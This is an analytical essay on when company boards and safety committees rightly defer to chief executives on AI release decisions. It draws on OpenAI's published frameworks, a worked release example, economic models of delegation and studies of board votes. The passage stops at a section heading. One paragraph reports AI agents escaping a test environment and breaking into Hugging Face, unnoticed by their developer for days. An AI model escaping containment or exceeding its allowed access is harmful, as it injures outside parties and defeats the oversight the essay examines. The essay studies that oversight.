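# When boards and AI safety committees defer to chief executives on safety decisions

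## What does it mean for a board to defer to a chief executive on safety?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Somebody then has to judge whether the company can safely keep training the model, let staff use it, or release it to the public. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that person is the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. The board of directors oversees the decision, partly through a safety committee made up of directors.

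A board defers when it accepts the chief executive's recommendation because of who makes it, without forming its own judgement. Directors usually know far less about the model than the chief executive does, so deferring can be sensible, as it is for a patient to follow a surgeon's advice. But it can also leave nobody overseeing the decision.

### From test results to approval

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and plans to release it, that is, to make it available outside the company, in three weeks. Its procedure follows the order in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for models that could cause severe harm. Other companies use other bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, lists internal safety councils at Google DeepMind and, at Anthropic, escalation of high-risk cases to the board and a separate trust. (Anthropic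 has since rewritten its policy.)

The evaluation staff first run automated tests, and for each they have chosen in advance a score that would signal a dangerous level of ability. Suppose that score is 60 per cent on a hacking test and the model gets 52. Two of the testers suspect that it would reach 60 if they had another fortnight and gave it better software tools. Their suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI itself treats any one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The staff put the scores and "any noteworthy observations" into a Capabilities Report, but leave out the transcripts. The report also lacks results from tests they had no time to run, and the executives effectively decide how much time they have when they set the launch date.

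The report goes to an internal advisory group made up of company leaders, not directors. The group can call for deeper tests, find that the model has crossed the threshold, or find that it has not and recommend nothing further. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it also reads a Safeguards Report on how harm might come about, how well the protections work and what risk remains. Here the group compares 52 with 60, discusses the testers' doubt for ten minutes and recommends release with some extra monitoring. The testers' doubt is reduced to a sentence about the limits of the testing. At OpenAI, the company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and the group undertakes to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

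The chief executive receives a one-page summary in which the advisory group places the model below the threshold, recommends release and advises monitoring. He also knows things the group did not weigh, such as a rival's launch date and the consequences of a month's delay, and he approves the release. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster".

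OpenAI announced in its *Update on safety and security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the board's safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases. In the example, the chief executive's office next writes the slides for the committee, chooses their place on the agenda and books the meeting for four days before launch. The slide on the evaluations reads "below threshold in all categories". Like every earlier summary, it is accurate, but it no longer mentions the two testers or their fortnight. The full board later receives one line in the committee's report.

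Under OpenAI's framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports, but the board holds the power to reverse those decisions. The framework does not require the committee to vote before a launch, so a release goes ahead if the directors stay silent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to these 2025 provisions for details of how the company governs deployment. The provisions may not last, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of them was under way.

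Executives also influence what the board learns by deciding how to organise the testers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject. Constantin (2026) concluded in *OpenAI preparedness team* that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety. Even on OpenAI's account, what the board learns depends heavily on what that one manager passes on.

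### Deference, delegation and rubber-stamping

Directors defer when they cannot judge a hacking test and accept the release because the chief executive has been careful before. If the board had instead resolved in January that the chief executive could release any model below the threshold without asking, it would have delegated the decision openly and in advance, and everyone would know who answers for it. Deference is harder to see because the records suggest that the directors reached their own judgement, although they relied on the chief executive's.

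The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the example, the board has formal authority because the company's rules entitle it to reverse the release. The chief executive has most of the real authority because his staff hold the test records and his office decides which records the directors see. In Aghion and Tirole's formal model of who acquires information, real authority depends on how information is distributed. They also list overload and urgency among the factors that affect subordinates' real authority, and the board faces both, with a crowded agenda four days before launch.

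Rubber-stamping is approval that the directors would have given whatever the evidence showed. The minutes of a meeting can't show whether this happened, because it depends on what the directors would have done if the evidence had been different. Suppose the model had scored 75 instead of 52. If the chief executive would then have recommended a delay and the committee would have agreed, its approval at 52 did depend on the evidence, through the chief executive. The decision is sound, though the committee added nothing to it. But if he would have found a reason to launch at 75 as well, and the committee would still have agreed, its approval was worthless as a check.

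### What part-time directors can do

Most directors have other work. When OpenAI set up its safety committee as an independent body in 2024, the chair was the head of a university department, and one of the other three members was running another company. People with jobs like these cannot sit in on test runs or read thousands of transcripts. They rely on management both for the facts and to tell them which facts exist, so a director who has never heard of the extra two weeks of testing will not think to ask for them.

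On paper, directors can do a good deal:

- They can ask. OpenAI's committee may demand reports and information from the company's leadership.
- They can delay. Quartz, a business news site, reported in 2024 that the committee and the full board together could hold back a release until they had resolved their safety concerns.
- They can refuse. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision or order a different course.
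- They can replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's board tried to do in November 2023.

Directors can easily ask questions, but their other powers are harder to use, and using them responsibly requires stronger evidence, most of which only management can supply. A director who is vaguely uneasy about a model is in a weak position against a chief executive who has a launch date, a favourable recommendation and a staff of specialists.

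The powers may still do some good when nobody uses them. An executive who expects a committee to ask how long the testing lasted has a reason to allow more time for it. That effect depends on the executive believing the directors would notice a poor answer and act on it.

### How safety differs from ordinary business

Boards rely on executives for almost everything, including prices, hiring and new factories. This is usually acceptable because directors see the results. If a chief executive's forecasts keep failing, the directors find out within a few quarters and can trust him less.

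Directors have much less to learn from when harms are rare. If each release carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster under one chief executive and a 0.1 per cent chance under another, the probability of ten releases without a disaster is about 90 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second. A clean record of ten releases is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the safer executive, and directors learn almost nothing from it about which of the two they employ. They also cannot count on correcting a mistake afterwards. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One criterion for the dangers it tracks most closely is that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

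The people harmed may have no connection with the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI's position is that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, management could not have warned the directors any sooner.

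California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's internal culture, which he says "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claim. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

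The pressure for speed does not depend on how that case ends. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that it paused training of its most capable models even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. Lost sales or a rival's lead are visible as soon as a company delays, but nobody sees an accident that the delay prevented. A chief executive is responsible for both commercial losses and accidents, but hears about the commercial losses every week.

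OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These are real limits, but a director who wanted to check such a decision would need to understand both companies' safeguards, and would be hearing about them from the executive who wanted the change.

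### Training, internal use and release

The example concerned a release, but a model can do damage well before that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into three stages: research, when staff train and test it in closed environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI writes only that the company's judgements along the way "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee.

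*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how employees using a model internally can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. The model can therefore reach important data and systems before customers use it.

Developers' policies do address these earlier stages. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found commitments to test models during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level of ability, and during development for one at the higher "Critical" level, even if the company never plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI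 model at that level.

A committee can easily see none of this. In 2024 OpenAI promised its directors briefings on major releases. The July attack began in testing, so a committee that met only to consider releases would not have had it on the agenda. Some decisions during training also have to be made too quickly for any board to make them itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule under which staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false. Directors can approve such a rule in advance and ask afterwards how often staff followed it, which is delegation in the proper sense.

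Directors have more room to take part in decisions that take longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now. Such documentation would at least give directors something to question before training continued, though the company's own staff would presumably write it.

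Outsiders are beginning to see more of the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations whose evaluators would work inside the company. ITPro, a technology news site, reported that they would have access to model checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Assessors with that access might well find the two testers and hear about their fortnight. The published list does not mention the papers that go to the safety committee, or what the directors asked when they read them. Outsiders will therefore still find it hard to tell whether a board that approved a release had good reason to trust its chief executive or would have approved anything. When does relying on the executive improve safety decisions, and how would an outsider know?

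## When is it rational to accept the executive's recommendation?

A director who cannot judge whether a model is safe can still treat the chief executive's recommendation as evidence, to the extent that the executive recommends release more often when models are safe than when they are unsafe. A large difference should reassure the director, but if the executive recommends release equally often in both cases, the recommendation should have no effect on the director's view, no matter how much the executive knows about the model.

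### The recommendation as evidence

Suppose one model in ten is unsafe. Releasing a safe model gains 1 unit, releasing an unsafe one loses 20, and holding a model back neither gains nor loses anything. If p is the chance that a model is unsafe, releasing it is worth (1 − p) − 20p on average, which is positive only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Directors who know nothing else about a model should refuse to release it, because 10 per cent is more than twice that limit.

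Suppose the directors have an unbiased chief executive who catches 90 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. If 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, he recommends releasing 10 of those and 810 of the 900 safe ones. A model he recommends therefore has a 10 in 820 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.2 per cent. The directors should accept his recommendation even if none of them understands any of the tests.

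Suppose instead that half the time he recommends release regardless of the tests, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, and is as careful as before the other half. He now recommends 55 unsafe models and 855 safe ones, so the chance of harm is about 6.0 per cent. The directors would do better to refuse every release than to accept all his recommendations, even though 94 per cent of the models he recommends are safe. His warnings are still as reliable as the unbiased executive's, because he only stops a model when he has looked at the evidence. Half of the models that either executive stops are unsafe.

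With these numbers, the directors can tolerate an executive who ignores the evidence up to about 36 per cent of the time, but they will struggle to tell whether he exceeds that limit. The unbiased executive recommends 82 models in every 100 and the biased one 91. Over ten models, the directors would therefore expect about eight recommendations from the unbiased executive and nine from the biased one, and an unbroken run of approvals by the board is consistent with either.

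An independent check can make it rational to accept a biased executive's recommendation. Suppose outside reviewers examine every model he recommends. They are less accurate than he is at his best, catching only 60 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly stopping 10 per cent of safe ones. But because he and the reviewers miss different models, releasing only those that both approve lowers the chance of harm to about 2.8 per cent, well within the limit. The reviewers would be almost useless alone, since 4.7 per cent of the models they passed would be unsafe.

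If reviewers simply repeat the conclusion of management's briefing, the chance of harm stays at 6.0 per cent. If they do this for half the models and assess the rest themselves, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent, just inside the limit. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, scoring each safe release as 1 and each unsafe release as minus 20.

| What the directors do | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Chance that a released model is unsafe | Net gain |
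|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | −1,100 |
| Follow the unbiased executive | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | +610 |
| Follow the biased executive | 55 | 855 | 6.0% | −245 |
| Follow the biased executive and an independent check | 22 | 770 | 2.8% | +330 |
| Follow the biased executive and a check that repeats his briefing | 55 | 855 | 6.0% | −245 |
| Follow the independent check alone | 40 | 810 | 4.7% | +10 |

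A loss of 20 is small compared with the harms that OpenAI's framework covers. If an unsafe release did 100 times as much harm as a safe one did good, the limit would fall to about 1 per cent. The chance of harm after the unbiased executive recommended release would be 1.2 per cent, which is above that limit. Adding the independent reviewers would lower it to about 0.5 per cent, so directors would need a second check even when the executive is able and honest.

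### Why executives give vague advice

The biased executive in the example has a fixed habit, but economists usually assume that such an executive chooses his words to get the decision he wants and that the directors know it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, his reports are more precise the closer his preferences are to the receiver's. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria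 exist and supplied a correct one.

The standard illustration is the uniform-quadratic case. Suppose the board must decide how many people get early access to a model, and the best number is equally likely to be anything from zero to a million. The chief executive knows the best number and the directors do not. He always wants 100,000 more than that number, so his bias is 0.1, measured in millions. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number chosen and the number it prefers.

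Suppose the directors begin by believing whatever number he gives. If the best number is 400,000, he will say 500,000. Once they learn to subtract 100,000, he will say 600,000, so they cannot trust any exact figure from him. He can still credibly say "few" or "many". In the most informative equilibrium with a bias of 0.1, he says "few" when the best number is below 300,000 and "many" when it is above. The directors respond with the middle of the range, 150,000 or 650,000. He has no reason to lie at the boundary, because when the best number is exactly 300,000 he wants 400,000, which is equally far from both responses. The directors also learn more from "few" than from "many" because it covers a narrower range, so advice that goes against the executive's known leaning is again more informative.

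The directors' expected loss is the variance that remains after they hear the message, here about 0.031. If they ignored him and chose 500,000 every time, their expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Vagueness hurts the executive too, because his expected loss is the same remaining variance plus the square of his bias, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show. Both sides would therefore prefer the more informative equilibrium, but he cannot make a more precise statement believable.

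In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2000) considered avoiding this problem by having the principal, the party with the right to decide, delegate the decision. If the board lets the chief executive choose the number, he uses everything he knows and overshoots by 100,000. The directors' loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.010, about a third of their loss under the best communication. In this example, delegation beats communication whenever communication conveys any information. Delegation also beats deciding uninformed until the bias reaches about 0.29, where its square equals 1/12. Dessein found that the benefits of delegation depend on how closely the two sides' aims agree, how uncertain the environment is and how risk-averse the principal is.

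He also found that the principal sometimes does best to hand control to an intermediary, which limits the loss of control while preserving enough communication. For a board, the intermediary might be a head of safety who cares about the launch, but less than the chief executive does.

The published version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a principal, such as a board, is typically worse off keeping a veto than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An executive who fears a veto has reason to propose whatever the board will accept, even if his information supports something else. But Marino showed in 2007 that, in a different model, a veto can beat delegation even when the agent's bias is small, because it leads the agent to avoid some low-quality projects.

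### Why quadratic loss fits catastrophic harm badly

Dessein's case for delegation depends heavily on the assumption that losses grow with the square of the mistake. This implies that a small mistake does almost no harm, and that giving access to 100,000 people too many is just as bad as giving it to 100,000 too few. Both implications are reasonable for a factory's output or an advertising budget.

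Suppose instead that the best number of users is the largest number whose activity the company can watch closely enough to stop a serious attack. An executive with a bias of 0.1 exceeds that limit whenever he makes the decision. The resulting loss in the model is only 0.010, but even a small excess is dangerous if exceeding the limit can cause a disaster. Directors who kept the decision and took the middle of each range would exceed the limit about half the time. They could also choose a lower number, which they can't do if they delegate. When Aghion and Tirole model executives who lack formal authority, they rule out full delegation partly because the agent might sometimes impose very bad decisions.

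A release decision is also closer to a yes or a no than to a choice along a scale. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, modelled such a choice, with an agent advising a principal on whether to accept a project. The project is either good or bad. Rejecting it gives both sides nothing, and accepting a bad one gives both the same loss. The agent gets an extra private benefit if a good one is accepted. He sees an imperfect signal of the project's quality and makes a recommendation, which has no direct effect on his payoff and which the principal cannot verify.

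The agent recommends acceptance on weaker evidence than the principal would require. She hears only "accept", which covers both strong projects and some she would have refused had she seen the evidence. She may still be right to follow him, because the strong projects can outweigh the weak ones. Garfagnini and colleagues show that if she would refuse without advice, she follows every recommendation when the agent's bias is below a critical level and refuses every project when it is above that level.

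The release example fits this model, since the directors start only nine-tenths sure that the AI model is safe and would need to be 20/21 sure to approve its release. With the simple signal that Garfagnini and colleagues use as an illustration, the directors should follow the executive until his extra gain from a successful release reaches about 2.6 times the company's own gain. Their decisions get worse well before that point. The share of unsafe AI models released rises from about 10 per cent when the executive has no bias to 39 per cent at the limit, where following him is worth no more than refusing every release. This limit is generous because the model assumes that he bears the full loss from a bad release, as the board does.

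There is little reason to delegate a yes-or-no decision. When the agent's bias is small, the principal gets the same result by following his advice as by delegating, and when it is large, she does better by keeping the decision. If she has some information of her own, listening to detailed advice and then deciding is strictly better than handing over the decision in the cases she finds hard. She can overrule him when her own evidence is strong and otherwise rely on him.

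Garfagnini and colleagues found that advice also works better than a rule requiring both the principal and the agent to approve. Under that rule, the agent has less reason to be careful because the principal's vote will block some of his mistakes. A chief executive may treat a safety committee's approval the same way. If the committee is also relying on him to be careful, each is counting on the other to catch mistakes.

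In this model, an agent whose bias is above the critical level gets nothing approved, so he would benefit from credibly committing to a lower bias. A chief executive who expects a sceptical board has a similar reason to give up a bonus tied to the launch date.

### Why a stricter board may learn less

So far we have assumed that the executive has his information from the start. Aghion and Tirole ask how hard each side works to get it. In their model, the principal learns which projects are good with probability E and the agent with probability e, each at a cost that rises with effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could be worse. Let α be the average share of the full benefit that she gets from his favourite. Her expected benefit, before subtracting the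 cost of her own effort, is E + (1 − E)eα.

But e falls as E rises, because an executive who expects informed directors to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. Suppose α is 0.8 and, for illustration, each point added to the directors' chance of being informed lowers the executive's by a point. Directors who never inform themselves get 0.80, those who do so half the time get 0.70, and those who do so nine times in ten get 0.91. The half-involved board does worst of the three because it discourages the executive without learning enough to make up for his reduced effort.

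The argument applies to only some of a safety committee's work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or taking company property. In those cases, more checking makes the agent behave better without any offsetting loss. Directors similarly don't have to worry about stifling initiative when they check whether staff ran the tests they had promised for as long as they had promised. They have more reason for restraint when the executive is designing a new safeguard and might give up on an idea he expects them to reject.

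Checking recommendations may still lead the executive to share less information. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who holds facts that would make the principal's own investigation easier. When she can overrule him, he shares them only if he expects to gain more from her being well informed than from getting his own way. When their aims differ widely, he withholds them, and she would learn more if he had the formal authority.

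Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, apply this idea to chief executives. A board both advises the executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, the board can advise him better, but it can also monitor him better. An independent board monitors more strictly, so he may tell it less, and shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendlier to management. In an earlier version of the paper, the board might want to promise not to use what the executive tells it when assessing his performance. Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with the two-board systems common in Europe, in which one board can monitor while the other advises.

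A friendly board is a poor way to get an executive to share warnings. In ordinary business, the executive's openness improves a plan that he and the directors both want to succeed. A safety committee mainly needs to hear when a plan should stop, and hearing it does little good if the executive confides in the committee because it is unlikely to act. A narrower promise might work better. The board would not penalise an executive for reporting a bad test result, but would penalise him for hiding one.

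Aghion and Tirole also suggest how uninformed directors can use their formal authority. They distinguish hard information, which the recipient can verify, from soft information, which the recipient cannot. Suppose one of the possible projects would harm the principal, and the agent has hard evidence of which one. The principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent discloses evidence that rules out the harmful project, and then accept his choice among the rest.

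For a release, the complete test records are hard information, at least if someone on the committee can read them, while a slide reading "below threshold in all categories" is soft. A committee that approves a release when it hears no bad news rewards the executive for keeping quiet. If it refuses to approve until it has the records, the executive can't launch without providing them. The timing of the request also matters. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

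### Whether insiders or outsiders should control the board

Outside directors sometimes know things the executives do not. A former head of an electricity company may understand better than any AI researcher what an attack on the grid would do. In *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, Harris and Raviv (2008) asked whether outside directors or insiders, the directors who work for the company, should control a board when each group has part of the relevant knowledge. They concluded that shareholders are sometimes better off with insiders in control.

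In the 2005 draft by Harris and Raviv, the best decision is the sum of two unknown quantities. The insiders learn one through their work. The outsiders can learn the other, but only by putting effort into applying their general expertise to the company. The insiders want a larger figure than is best for profits, and losses are again quadratic. Suppose each quantity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the insiders' bias is 0.1, and the two groups share no information. If the outsiders have not learned their quantity, the average loss is about 0.167 when they decide for themselves and 0.093 when they leave the decision to the insiders. If they have learned it, the average loss when they decide for themselves falls to 0.083, making that slightly the better choice.

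Control also affects whether outside directors study the subject. Outsiders in control can decide without having learned anything, but insiders in control will not hand a decision to ignorant outsiders. Giving insiders control can therefore push outsiders to prepare. Enlarging the board may not help, because each outsider is tempted to leave the reading to the others. One director with an even chance of mastering the subject is more useful than four with a one-in-ten chance each, because the chance that at least one of the four masters it is only 34 per cent.

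Harris and Raviv measure success by profit and assume that outside directors represent the owners perfectly, so their analysis leaves out a catastrophe that falls mainly on strangers. Including it would make the insiders' bias more harmful and strengthen the case for outside control. Directors also need not give up control merely because they know less, since people who control a decision they do not understand can still choose to follow someone who does. *Control of Corporate Decisions* (Harris and Raviv, 2010) rejects the parallel claim that shareholder control must reduce a company's value because shareholders lack the information for important decisions.

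Some experimental evidence supports leaving uninformed outsiders in charge. Harris and Raviv describe a 2003 study by Gillette and colleagues in which informed insiders and uninformed outsiders voted on projects. The insiders preferred to accept every project, the average project lost money, and the outsiders had a veto. In theory, either the outsiders would veto every project or only the profitable ones would go through. In the great majority of cases, only the profitable ones went through.

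The result depends on the average project being a bad one. Gillette and colleagues did not test the opposite case, but Harris and Raviv suspect that the outsiders would then accept everything and that their control would be worth nothing. In the release example, when the chance that a model is unsafe is 10 per cent, the average release loses 1.1, so directors have good reason to refuse unless the executive persuades them otherwise. If they initially believed the chance was only 3 per cent, the average release would gain 0.37, and they would approve a model even if the executive recommended every one. Each approval would be rational given the directors' beliefs, but together the approvals would amount to rubber-stamping. The directors' starting estimate of the danger therefore matters a great deal, and they should not take it from the executive whose recommendation they are judging.

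### Six conditions for rational deference

The models and the arithmetic point to six conditions under which directors can reasonably accept a recommendation they cannot evaluate themselves.

1. The executive knows more than they do about the question at issue. He will normally know more about the test results. He may know no more than they do about how much risk the public should bear, yet a recommendation to release answers both questions at once. Knowledge also cannot make up for bias. If he could identify every unsafe model but still recommended release regardless half the time, the chance of harm after his recommendation would be 5.3 per cent, above the 4.8 per cent limit.

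2. He shares the board's aims. An honest executive can fail this condition by counting the costs differently. Suppose he puts the loss from an unsafe release at 5 where the board puts it at 20, because most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. He would then think a release worthwhile at any risk below about 17 per cent, and would recommend the average model without testing it.

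3. He has something to lose if he is wrong. In the illustrative version of Garfagnini and colleagues' model, an executive with no extra gain from release must still feel at least 5.5 of the 20 units of loss himself before the directors are right to follow him. A chief executive can lose his job, his wealth and his good name, but once those are gone a larger disaster costs him no more. Directors can make him more careful by treating a misleading briefing as grounds for dismissal even when no accident follows.

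4. He has a relevant track record. Ten releases without a disaster reveal very little, but ten forecasts that the directors can check reveal much more. Suppose a reliable executive's forecasts of test results come true 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one's 60 per cent. Getting nine out of ten right is then almost ten times as likely for the reliable executive. The forecasts have to concern the same kind of judgement, since a talent for launching products is weak evidence of a talent for spotting dangerous ones. Directors who rely on a learned system, an AI system whose behaviour comes from training, need a relevant record for it as well.

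5. His errors are independent of the other checks. Separate offices do not guarantee this. In the release described earlier, the advisory group, the chief executive and the board's committee all relied on the same test score. If that score was too low, all three made the same mistake, and having three approvals was no safer than having one.

6. The directors can check him afterwards. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop him later at some cost. She steps in only when the harm she discovers is larger than the cost of stopping. That is too late if the harm is sudden and permanent, but directors need not wait for harm before they look. Suppose they pick one recommendation in five at random and have someone compare the briefing with the full records. An executive who leaves out damaging evidence on ten occasions then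 has about an 89 per cent chance that they will examine at least one of them. For that to work, the company has to keep the records, and someone other than the chief executive has to choose which ones to open.

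## How often do boards refuse a chief executive, and what does a low rate show?

Boards almost never refuse a chief executive. In Israel and China, where researchers have been able to study records of individual board decisions, directors went against management in a few per cent of cases at most. Such a low rate may mean that most boards approve whatever management proposes, or that executives drop the proposals their boards would reject.

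### What the minutes of eleven companies record

Companies usually keep their board minutes secret. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, nine of them wholly state-owned. The minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in total, and record what everyone present said. Schwartz-Ziv coded each item by hand for whether the directors made a decision or only received an update, whether they followed the chief executive's proposal, and whether they asked for more information.

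The directors disagreed with the chief executive in 2.5 per cent of votes. They rejected his proposal outright in 0.9 per cent and accepted only part of it in another 1.5 per cent. The published article, *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), also gives 2.5 per cent. The working paper's abstract gives 3.3 per cent, but in the text that figure is the share of votes on which the directors disagreed with one another. The working paper gives the number of decisions as 1,037 in one place and 1,422 in another, so 2.5 per cent is only roughly 25 to 35 votes.

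The directors had only one option to consider in 99 per cent of cases. Some asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted to know which one the chief executive preferred. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, and the choice would dramatically change the company's reported results. The directors refused to choose and told the parties to agree among themselves. They took a position several months later, when they could no longer avoid it.

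The directors were more active before the vote. They asked for further information or an update on 8 per cent of issues, though the share ranged from 1 per cent at one company to 21 per cent at another. They took the initiative on 8.1 per cent of issues, for example by revising the terms of a lease. In 63 per cent of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

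Boards intervened less often on larger questions. They turned down or altered 1 per cent of proposals on business matters, against 4.5 per cent on personnel and benefits. One board discussed over two meetings which employees should get a company car and what type, then wrote a new policy. At another company, which had lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive negotiated with possible replacements, picked one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. A refusal rate leaves out decisions like that one, which nobody asked the board to approve, and would also leave out any AI release that went ahead under OpenAI's framework without a committee vote.

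This evidence comes from only eleven companies in one small country. Government ministers chose the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that directors with more money at stake would be more active. The minutes also omit anything the directors and the chief executive said to each other outside the meetings. Still, directors of large listed companies, mostly American, gave earlier researchers similar accounts of avoiding confrontation.

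### Individual votes in China

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to publish how their independent directors vote. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected the cases from 2004 to 2012 in which at least one independent director opposed a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings, and estimate that these were about 0.6 per cent of all board meetings. Only one director dissented in 597 of the cases. The board passed 92 per cent of the proposals, so about 70 failed in nine years, on a stock market that had almost 2,500 companies by 2012.

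The Chinese figure of 0.6 per cent counts meetings at which any independent director dissented. The Israeli figure of 2.5 per cent counts decisions in which the board as a whole departed from the chief executive's proposal, so the two are not directly comparable.

A dissenting director who lost the vote could still warn people outside the company. Share prices fell by 2.0 to 2.6 per cent on average around the announcement of a dissent, newspapers wrote more about the company, and banks lent it less. The securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. The United States has no comparable disclosure rule, so a director of an American AI developer who votes against a release and loses alerts nobody outside the company unless he also speaks publicly or resigns.

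Jiang and colleagues also compared directors who voted on the same proposal at the same meeting. Directors who shared a home town, a former employer, a military unit or a university cohort with the company's chair, chief executive or ultimate owner were less likely to dissent. So were directors who ran other companies. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, perhaps because they knew most about the legal risks. The proposal's quality cannot explain these differences, because it was the same for every director compared, so a vote in favour is evidence about the director as well as the proposal.

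### Directors appointed under the current chief executive

A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Such a director may have no job or business ties with the company, and so count as independent under stock-exchange rules, but still owe the seat partly to the chief executive he is supposed to monitor. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured co-option at about 1,500 large, medium and small American listed companies between 1996 and 2010. On average, 69 per cent of directors were independent, but 47 per cent were co-opted. Only about a third were independent and had joined the board before the chief executive took office.

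Coles and colleagues then measured how much a poor share return raised the chance that a chief executive would be dismissed. They compared an average board with one on which co-option was one standard deviation higher, which on a board of ten means about three more co-opted directors. The link between returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker on the more co-opted board, and it nearly vanished when every director was co-opted. With the extra co-option, the chief executive's pay was about 7 per cent higher and investment about 3 per cent higher. The share of independent directors, which regulators usually look at, did little to explain dismissals.

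These are correlations, and an unusually talented chief executive might both stay long enough to see many new directors arrive and deserve to keep his job after a bad year. Coles and colleagues tried to address this by studying companies that had to add independent directors after 2002, when the two main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of them. The new directors joined after the chief executive had taken office, so a reform meant to strengthen boards made them more co-opted. The results were broadly similar for these companies. Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, and the link with investment disappeared when they adjusted for differences between industries instead of between companies.

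Co-option may also have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* presents evidence that such boards encourage innovation because managers have less reason to fear for their careers if a risky project fails. That is an advantage when failure costs only the company's money, but it is much less attractive when the project is an AI model that could injure outsiders, because fear of losing the job is one thing that would make the executive careful.

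This study did not cover safety decisions. But co-opted boards were slower to act on bad share returns, even though returns are public and easy to read. They would probably be at least as slow to act on an ambiguous test result that the chief executive had already described as reassuring.

### Why directors who doubt vote yes

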